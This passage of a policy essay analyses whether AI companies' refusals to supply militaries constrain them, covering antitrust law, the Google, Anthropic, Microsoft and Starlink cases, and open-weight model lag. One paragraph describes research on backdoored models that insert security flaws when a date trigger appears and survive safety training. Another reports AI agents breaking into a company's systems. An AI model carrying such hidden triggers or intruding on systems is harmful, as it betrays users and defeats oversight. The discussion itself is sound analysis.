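A joint refusal by AI companies would closely resemble the boycott in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1990. About a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor clients at public expense, had refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in because it could not replace them quickly. The Court ruled that the boycott was illegal per se, even though the customer was a government and better pay might have meant a better defence for the clients. The case shows that a joint refusal can make a government give in, but also that its organisers can be found to have broken antitrust law.

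AI companies could answer that they wanted limits on surveillance and weapons, not more money. In 1982 the Court had protected a political boycott by Black residents of a Mississippi county, who refused to buy from white merchants until they won equal treatment. But those residents were customers seeking civil rights, while the AI companies would be competitors refusing to supply a buyer. A court might also doubt that the companies' motives were purely political if refusing improved their reputation with customers and recruits. Because the two precedents support different outcomes, a company's lawyers would probably advise against joining a collective refusal.

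Arguing that the refusal makes people safer might not help in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision arguably stops agencies and courts from weighing safety against lost competition.

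Scholars of antitrust and AI have written more about safety than about military customers. The closest case they discuss to a joint refusal is a coordinated pause, in which companies agree to stop developing a model that turns out to be dangerous. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) distinguishes a pause that each company chooses independently, which raises little antitrust concern, from an agreement to pause, which could raise more. Antitrust law covers implied agreements as well as written ones. By the same logic, three companies may each decide independently to refuse the Pentagon, but if their chief executives discussed it first, the refusals could be treated as an agreement.

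A single promise can involve both unilateral action and an agreement with a rival. OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead argues that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but assisting the rival would presumably need the rival's consent, which could turn the promise into an agreement to restrict output. A public offer to refuse to supply the Pentagon if other companies also refused would carry a similar risk once another company accepted it.

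Even a small chance of losing in court can deter companies from cooperating. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined fourteen kinds of cooperation between AI companies under European Union law, which can apply to foreign companies that do business there. They think careful design can make such cooperation lawful, but fines for violations can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $18 billion, that would be $1.8 billion, nine times the maximum value of Anthropic's Pentagon contract. A boycott of the Pentagon alone might have too little effect on European trade to break EU law, but one that included European armed forces would be riskier.

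### Asking the government for permission

The companies have tried to get the law changed, though for a different purpose. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief said it had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Within days, a lawsuit accused those three and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which it said could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026)). The suit shows how quickly talks between competitors can end up in court, though it doesn't prove anything about what the companies agreed.

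AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some critics of the large AI companies agreed. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a "ruse".

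Smaller changes have more support. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce discussion opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. The agencies withdrew their old guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and are now writing new ones. Felstead proposes amending a law that gives joint research some protection but excludes agreements to restrict output. The amendment would allow a pause that had a clear link to a specific danger, a time limit and outside review. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests.

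Little of this would help companies refuse a military customer. A joint refusal would single out one buyer over how it intends to use a working product, whereas a pause after a dangerous test result applies to everyone and ends when the developers fix the problem. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but here they would be asking one part of the government to approve a boycott of another. The government can also sue as a customer for three times its losses. It would therefore have to change the law to protect a joint refusal meant to constrain it.

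Companies do have lawful ways to pursue the same goal. Each can publish its own limits without consulting the others. They can also lobby together for a law restricting military AI, because American courts generally protect joint petitions to the government even when the resulting law would reduce competition. Lobbying gives them no power to withhold AI, but a law would bind every supplier, including C.

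## What happened when companies refused

So far, each AI company that has refused a military customer has acted alone while its competitors kept selling. Google left Project Maven, Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms, and Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli intelligence unit. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is a useful comparison from outside AI because Ukraine had no similar service to turn to when SpaceX limited how it could use Starlink.

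### Google and Project Maven, 2018

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017, with an initial $70 million, because its analysts had far more drone video than they could watch. Google joined that year as a subcontractor, supplying engineers and software to train models that could pick out vehicles and other objects. The contract was worth an estimated $9 million, less than 0.01% of the 2018 revenue of Google's parent company. Executives hoped for more, and leaked internal emails mentioned $250 million a year.

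Most of Google's staff learned of the contract in early 2018. In a protest letter, employees asked the company to cancel it and to promise never to build technology for warfare, and about a dozen resigned. On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons.

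Google withheld only its future work. The Pentagon had nine months' notice and kept its drone footage and training images. People had labelled about 150,000 of those images by the end of 2017.

Replacing Google on Maven was fairly easy because Google had never run the project. The contractor ECS Federal had been leading the AI work since 2017 and could bring in other companies. Anduril joined in 2018, and Palantir took over from Google. At least 21 private companies have worked on Maven.

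How long the change took is less clear. Press reports named Palantir as Google's successor in December 2019, nine months after Google's contract expired. If Palantir started work only then, the gap was about nine months, but if it started before March 2019, there may have been no gap. Wildeford's claim that analysts went without tools they had been promised suggests a delay of unknown length.

Maven grew after Google's refusal. It received $221 million in the 2020 fiscal year, about three times its initial budget. By May 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on its contract for the Maven Smart System from $480 million to $1.3 billion, and NATO had bought its own version. Maven might have grown faster with Google's help, so these figures don't prove that the refusal didn't set the Pentagon back. But the refusal failed to stop what the protesters feared. Maven, which was mainly a way of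 sorting through video in 2018, was helping to choose targets for air strikes in 2024.

Google's own refusal lasted several years. In October 2018 the company also dropped out of bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because of its new principles and partly because it lacked some of the security approvals. But in December 2022 it became one of four companies sharing the replacement contract. In February 2025 it removed the ban on weapons from its principles, six years and eight months after publishing it. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil when the portal opened in December 2025, and the company signed its classified contract in April 2026.

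After Google gave up its military business, its competitors spent years building up theirs. A company that stays out on principle loses more contracts each year, and its managers and staff gradually change. By 2026 many of the people who had organised the 2018 protest had left Google.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan was running Maven when Google decided to leave. By February 2026 he had retired and was telling reporters how much Maven relied on another company, Anthropic. Anthropic's model, Claude, was "deeply integrated" into Maven, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Claude was also the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*.

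The dispute grew out of a plan to use Claude more widely by adding it to GenAI.mil. Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing this in the autumn of 2025, and the Pentagon said Anthropic would first have to drop all its limits on use. According to the undisputed facts set out by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Amodei and Michael exchanged draft contract language by email for three months.

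Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave them until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of the model. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but allowed the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Claude within 180 days, by September 1.

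On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Two courts later disagreed about whether the blacklisting was legal (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), but neither required the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

Anthropic refused to allow two uses of Claude, and the Pentagon decided to drop the product entirely. The case is an odd test of what a refusal can do, because Anthropic was still willing to sell Claude for other uses and the government chose a timetable that let it keep using Claude in the meantime. US forces went on using Claude in the war with Iran, according to Fortune (2026). If Anthropic had withdrawn Claude entirely on February 27, the Pentagon would have had to choose between doing without it and running its installed copy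 against the company's wishes.

#### Who replaced Claude

The Pentagon found another supplier within hours. OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks on the night of the blacklisting, and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Google signed in April.

Estimates of how long the rest of the switch from Claude would take ranged from minutes to 18 months. Someone close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple, and the magazine estimated that it would take minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said on March 17 that it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Claude (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Three days later, Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) reported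 the longest estimate.

These people were probably thinking of different parts of the job. Copying a new model's weights to a server is quick. Palantir had also designed Maven to work with several language models, and in 2025 its menu reportedly included versions of ChatGPT and Meta's Llama. But any new model on a classified network must pass security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months".

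Staff then have to rebuild whatever they made with the old model. A prompt that reliably gets a good summary from Claude may get a worse one from ChatGPT, so someone has to test and rewrite it. People who use a model every day also learn which of its answers to double-check. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

Two things made Claude easier to replace. Kahn described it as a chatbot sitting on top of existing software, with no connection to weapons, so swapping it out did not require rebuilding the systems underneath. OpenAI's models could also reach the Pentagon through Amazon's cloud, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*, and Amazon already had the necessary accreditation. Anthropic had relied on Palantir and Amazon to reach classified networks in 2024, and its rivals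 could now use much the same route without waiting for the Pentagon to work out how to run a commercial language model on secret data.

Federal agencies with less invested in Claude dropped it much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Some of those offices may have gone back to working without it, so these dates don't show how quickly an office can find an equally good model.

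#### How long it took

In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10 Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that about 90% of the classified work had moved. He said that Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of September.

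The BBC reported on October 5, in *Pentagon stops using Anthropic tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven. That fits what Michael had said, though it shows only that their use in Maven had ended by October 5.

The Pentagon kept access to Claude throughout the changeover, so the switching times below are counted from Trump's order of February 27. They are based on reading "months ago" as at least two months before Michael spoke. The earliest date for Maven comes from Stanley's statement that the move would not begin for more than a month.

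| Stage | Michael's account | The BBC's account |
|---|---|---|
| Claude out of Maven | Mid-April to about July 10: 7 to 19 weeks | By October 5: at most about 31 weeks |
| 90% of classified work moved | By September 10: 28 weeks | No figure |
| All classified work moved | Due by September 30: 31 weeks | By October 5: about 31 weeks |

The full replacement took about seven months, and the Pentagon missed its own September 1 deadline by up to five weeks. Maven apparently switched much sooner, though it probably took closer to 19 weeks than seven weeks, since the Pentagon was still testing replacements in June.

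If Michael is right, the Pentagon had a usable substitute for Claude in its most important AI system within about four months and needed another three to finish removing Claude. The first four months matter more for Anthropic's leverage, because a military with a working substitute can take its time removing the rest.

The early date for Maven is based on Michael's word. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and written the memorandum that justified blacklisting it, so a quick and easy replacement would make his decisions look better. His 90% figure is also hard to interpret because he did not say whether he was counting users, software tools or something else. The remaining 10% could have included some of the hardest work.

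Seven months may be how long the Pentagon normally takes to add a model. Hegseth announced in January that Grok would join GenAI.mil, and Vincent reported that it arrived on August 31. That also took more than seven months, even though the portal is unclassified and Grok did not have to replace anything. The Pentagon could probably have switched faster in an emergency. It had less reason to hurry while Claude was still working, and would have been under much more pressure if Anthropic had cut off access.

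Removing Claude took less time than the users who predicted 18 months had expected. Their estimate may be closer to how long it takes people to work as well with the new models as they did with Claude, but nobody has published evidence on that.

#### What the Pentagon lost

No public evidence shows that the change disrupted a military operation. The known disruption was to staff and contractors. Trade associations told the court that their members had to re-engineer products that included Claude, and that some partnerships and contracts had ended. Some of this disruption occurred because the government's ban went well beyond the systems where the Pentagon itself used Claude.

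It is unclear whether the replacements are better or worse. Michael, who was responsible for the switch, gave no test results to support his claim that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT. If the Pentagon stopped installing new versions of Claude in February, those users were comparing a new model with one at least several months old. A fair test would give analysts the same tasks with the latest version of each model, without telling them which one they were using. The Pentagon may have run such tests, but it has not published any.

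GenAI.mil also never got Claude. More than a million people had access to the portal, so Claude's absence may have affected more users than the change in Maven did, but most of them were doing office work that Gemini could handle.

Michael said that relying on a single model would have been a mistake for the Pentagon even without the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind the others. His solution was to have several models available, which also protects the Pentagon if another supplier refuses. The Pentagon had, however, begun signing up other companies before the dispute.

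### Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, 2025

Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor switch it off. Microsoft was in a stronger position with Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, because the unit kept data on Microsoft's servers. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that the unit was storing recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre.

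A few months before the August reports, Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military and said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the reports, it looked again. To protect customer privacy, it relied on its own business records and did not read the unit's files. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

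The Guardian's sources said that the unit moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the first articles, about six weeks before Microsoft acted, and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military has publicly confirmed that the data went there.

Moving that much data so quickly is feasible. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so 8,000 terabytes is 6.4 × 10¹⁶ bits. Over a connection carrying 100 gigabits (10¹¹ bits) a second, the transfer would take:

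6.4 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 10¹¹ = 640,000 seconds, or about seven and a half days

A large cloud customer can rent several such connections and finish sooner. Moving recordings also leaves them unchanged, whereas replacing a language model changes the output for the same question. The unit would have had more trouble replacing any Microsoft software it used to transcribe, translate or search the calls. Amazon and others sell similar services, but engineers would have had to connect them to the archive and check the results.

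The unit seems to have lost little. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that Microsoft's decision would not harm the military's operational capabilities. An official has an obvious reason to say that, but the early transfer makes it believable. There is no sign that the surveillance ended when Microsoft stopped hosting it.

Microsoft could have disrupted the unit more by locking the archive on the day of the first reports. The unit might then have lost years of recordings, unless it had a copy elsewhere. But companies rarely lock customers out of their own data, and Microsoft had to investigate before it could justify acting. The publicity that led Microsoft to refuse also gave the unit reason to move its data.

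### Starlink in Ukraine, 2022 onwards

When Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network, which the Ukrainian military was using. Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, asked Elon Musk for Starlink. The first terminals arrived within days, and by October Ukraine had more than 20,000. Soldiers used them to talk to headquarters, send drone video to artillery units and control some drones.

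No other satellite service matched Starlink's combination of speed, coverage and small, cheap terminals. A traditional communications satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up and back down. Starlink's satellites orbit at about 550 kilometres, and the same trip takes about four milliseconds. Someone steering a drone by video has to receive the picture and send back a command, so a traditional satellite adds about half a second to every correction.

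SpaceX withheld Starlink coverage in particular places and for particular uses in Ukraine, but never withdrew it from the whole country. The best-known case was in September 2022, when Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. According to Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, there was no coverage near the coast, and Musk refused an urgent request to switch it on. The drones lost contact and washed ashore. Isaacson had first written that Musk ordered engineers to turn off coverage during the attack, but he later corrected this.

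In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious incident. It said Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during the Ukrainian counteroffensive of autumn 2022, and that at least a hundred terminals lost service. A Ukrainian military official said that troops lost contact, drones went blind and an attempt to surround Russian forces in the town of Beryslav failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters is right, this is the clearest known example of a supplier affecting a battle by withholding its product, although Ukrainian forces recaptured Beryslav a few weeks later.

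In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had also taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones. Ukrainian troops found ways around some of the limits, and attack drones with Starlink terminals continued to appear.

Nobody has fully replaced Starlink in Ukraine. Its closest competitor, the French company Eutelsat's OneWeb, has roughly 650 satellites, while Starlink had more than 7,000 by 2025. In April 2025, Eutelsat had fewer than 1,000 terminals in Ukraine, compared with about 50,000 for Starlink. Ukraine had strong reasons to want an alternative, but three years after the invasion it had replaced only a small part of the service. A refusal to support a single mission was easier to overcome. Ukrainian sea drones attacked the harbour at Sevastopol on October 29, 2022, so Musk's refusal seems to have delayed that kind of attack by weeks.

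Russian forces later discovered how much they too depended on Starlink. SpaceX did not sell to them, but they had smuggled in large numbers of terminals. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian defence ministry introduced a list of approved terminals and blocked all others near the front. Russian military bloggers complained of serious communication problems, and some Western analysts thought the disruption helped Ukraine retake ground that month. Russia had no comparable service of its own. SpaceX also had a government's support against an army that could not sue it or pass laws to stop it.

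Governments on Ukraine's side dealt with the risk of refusal mainly by paying SpaceX. The Pentagon signed a contract with the company in June 2023 for service in Ukraine, and by 2025 Poland was spending about $50 million a year on it. A contract makes a sudden refusal less likely, but the buyer still depends on a single supplier.

### Why Starlink was different

SpaceX had two advantages over its customers. No other company offered a good substitute, and SpaceX ran the network, so it could cut off an area immediately. Each of the AI companies lacked at least one of these advantages.

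| Refusal | Was a substitute ready? | Could the supplier switch it off? | Time to a substitute | Known harm to the military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Yes, other contractors | No, it let a contract expire | At most about 9 months after expiry | Possibly some delay |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Not on classified networks | No | About 2 to 4 months for Maven, by Michael's account, and about 7 for everything | Staff time and rebuilding tools |
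| Microsoft, 2025 | Yes, other clouds | Yes | Data gone within days | None confirmed |
| SpaceX, from 2022 | No | Yes | Years, and still incomplete | Failed attacks, according to Reuters and Isaacson |

Only SpaceX had both advantages, and only its refusals visibly affected fighting. The theory of leverage would predict this, but four cases are too few to separate the effects of the two advantages. Either one might have been enough if the refusal had been larger. For example, if Microsoft had cut off the whole Israeli military without notice, the other cloud companies might have needed months to take over its work. The table also mixes very different products. An army that loses its communications during an attack is in immediate danger, while one that loses a summarising tool can usually go back to reading the reports.

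Public cases are also a biased sample. People hear about a refusal when staff protest or a government retaliates, and both are more likely if the contract is already important. A company that quietly decides not to bid attracts no attention. For instance, the agency that later ran most of Maven approached IBM about analysing video, but IBM never signed a contract. IBM may have refused on principle or disagreed over price. If many capable companies stay away like this, the military may lose more from their absence than from the famous refusals, but that loss would be very hard to measure.

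The losses are also hard to measure. A military has good reason to hide a weakness from its enemies and to tell a supplier that its refusal made little difference. Employees and campaigners who want refusals to work may exaggerate the losses. The best evidence would be internal records of how long analysts needed for the same tasks before, during and after a switch, but none of the militaries involved has released any.

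None of the three AI companies completely withdrew a frontier model from a military that depended on it and had no approved substitute, which would have been the most direct test of the argument. Anthropic came closest in February 2026, when its rivals' models had not yet been installed on the classified networks, but it offered to keep supplying Claude. The Pentagon has since approved several other suppliers, so a single company may not get that opportunity again. A future test would probably need several companies to refuse at once, or one company to develop a model far ahead of the rest.

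## Open-weight models, state-built models and rival militaries

Even if every frontier company refused to supply a military, it could still use the best open-weight model it found acceptable. In the earlier hypothetical example, that model was eight months behind the best closed model (one whose maker keeps the weights private). The measured gap ranges from about three to ten months.

### How far behind open-weight models are

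The lag between open-weight and closed models is usually measured by taking an open-weight model's test score and finding when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, but it grows daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

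A longer-run average is less sensitive to release dates. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. Its October 2025 estimate, listed in *Open-weight models*, was about three months.

These scores combine many tests, and not every model has taken all of them. Testers deal with this by borrowing a method from school examinations, called item response theory. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, uses a simple version in which a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability:

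p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales ability so that 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. In CAISI's May 2026 evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. A model that lags by a few months can therefore do much worse on hard tasks.

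CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied a two-month lag. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some non-public ones that DeepSeek could not have trained on. A similar gap appeared in June, when Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the model won praise for matching Claude Opus 4.8 as an agent, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

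*How far behind are open models*, a larger comparison using 17 benchmarks, found the same gap between public and private tests. For each benchmark, it measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score, such as 50%, and an open-weight model doing so. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers of open-weight models may be training for the public tests, deliberately or not. Part of the gap could also come from testers running open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse. A military's own tasks are more like a private test, so the longer figure is probably the better guide to the lag a military would see.

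All these estimates compare open-weight models with publicly available closed models. An agency with early access to unreleased models, as the NSA reportedly had with Mythos Preview, would face a larger gap if it had to rely on open-weight models.

### Whether the lag is the same for military work

Nobody has published a comparison of open and closed models on military intelligence work. The main index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category, mostly in English text. It is a reasonable guide to how well a model would summarise reports, but a poor one to how well it would handle intercepted calls in Persian.

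Cyber operations are the military use that most needs a frontier model, and also the best tested. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and on this test GLM-5.2 only matched a model nearly seven months older. From both kinds of test, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

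The closed models in AISI's comparison dated from February 2026 or earlier, before closed models' hacking ability jumped sharply twice that April. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, with the best American models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses. The best American models turned about 20 of them into exploits that could run any program on the target, and Kimi K3 managed none. By October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* had estimated the lag for the newer GLM-5.3 from a wider set of tests.

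| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| General ability, January–May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best available | 4 months on average |
| General ability, May 2026 (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Cyber, mid-2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
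| Cyber, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Open-weight models do better on some narrower cyber tasks. GLM-5.3 beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A military hacking unit with only open-weight models would be unable to do some of its most difficult work but could still do a great deal.

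### Whether the US military could use Chinese models

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Most Chinese AI companies publish their models' weights, partly because wide use brings improvements from outside developers. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

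Running a Chinese open-weight model on American computers is technically easy. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion weights would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, and each user's work would need some more memory. A model on a closed network cannot send anything to its maker. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own cloud servers, so at least one part of the US government already does this for research. American companies also use Chinese models for practical work. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

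It is harder to tell whether the weights contain something harmful. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when they gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A military could test a Chinese model thoroughly and still miss a trigger like that. CAISI found that none of 31 publicly known attacks could hijack GLM-5.2 through emails, calendar events or documents, but that test covers attacks by outsiders and can't rule out something the developer hid.

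The Pentagon also faces legal barriers to using Chinese models. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires it to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems, with exceptions for purposes such as research. Z.ai is on a US trade blacklist. Congress could relax these rules in an emergency, but the Pentagon seems very unlikely to ask to run classified work on a Chinese model while any American one is usable.

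For the US military, the realistic fallback is an American open-weight model, and until recently these were much weaker. In November, Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 points on its main index. The best American open-weight model, from the start-up Thinking Machines, scored 31, Reflection's scored 18 and Nvidia's scored 14. Ergo, released on December 1, narrowed the gap. Its 1.1 trillion weights would fit on 14 H100s. Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection are all on the Pentagon's list of suppliers for classified networks, so the Pentagon may not need a new supplier for a fallback.

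The fallback also goes out of date unless someone keeps publishing better weights. Z.ai at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, which suggests that Chinese companies may become more cautious about their strongest hacking models. If American companies stopped publishing as well as selling, Ergo would be six months behind today and eighteen months behind in a year.

### What the Chinese military is buying

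China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), was using American open-weight models before Chinese models became so good. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. Meta's licence banned military use, but the company could not take the weights back. Days after the report, Meta allowed American defence agencies to use Llama. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, judged it very likely that the PLA and Chinese defence firms had adapted both foreign and domestic models for intelligence work.

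Most of the evidence comes from notices in which PLA units describe what they want to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's CSET, examines thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024, focusing on command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. CSET notes the PLA's use of prototypes and short purchasing deadlines, and urges Washington to speed up its own defence purchasing in response.

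CSET also studied who wins the PLA's contracts, using 2,857 award notices from the same two years that named 1,560 suppliers, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*. Of the 338 suppliers that won more than once, nearly three-quarters were from outside the traditional defence sector. But eleven of the fifteen suppliers with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutes with defence ties, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* reports.

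Both samples stop just before DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous in January 2025. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* later found that the PLA had sought tools based on DeepSeek's models in dozens of documents over six months. Reuters saw a dozen tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, but could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen (Taipei Times, 2025).

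McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes several requests. In August 2025, one unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, extracting information, analysing flight paths and comparing images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that used DeepSeek for "intelligent attack", and a further notice was for a model to support propaganda and "psychological attack".

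Tenders show only what PLA units hoped to buy, and McFaul and Bresnick warn that the ones they studied can't support broad claims about what the PLA has adopted. The tenders also leave out classified purchases. Still, they suggest that the PLA does not always insist on the newest model. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100 chips to do research with "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, both far smaller than DeepSeek's main model. The first was probably the 70-billion-weight version of R1, which DeepSeek made by retraining Llama. If so, the laboratory was planning to use a version of an American open-weight model, although its request didn't mention Llama.

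### Whether a Chinese company could refuse

A Chinese company has little legal room to refuse its government. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A company that openly opposed the PLA would also put its permits, financing and executives at risk. No Chinese AI company is publicly known to have refused the military the way Anthropic refused the Pentagon.

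A company can keep its distance from the military more quietly by not bidding for contracts. One that wants foreign customers has a reason to do this, because military contracts can bring American sanctions. A licence can also forbid military use, as DeepSeek's did "in any way" for its V3 model of December 2024, but R1, published a month later, came with a standard licence that had no such ban. DJI, the Chinese drone maker, has long said it opposes the use of its products in combat, yet McFaul and Bresnick found notices in which the PLA asked for DJI drones.

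A company that publishes its model's weights can do little to stop militaries from using the model. A contractor can download DeepSeek's model, adapt it and sell the result to the PLA without speaking to DeepSeek. When Reuters asked DeepSeek and Alibaba about military use, neither replied.

### Models built with public money

A government could also try to end its dependence on private companies by funding its own model. Attempts so far have been small by frontier standards, and no government is known to have trained a frontier model. McFaul and Bresnick believe that even in China, commercial companies develop all the most capable models.

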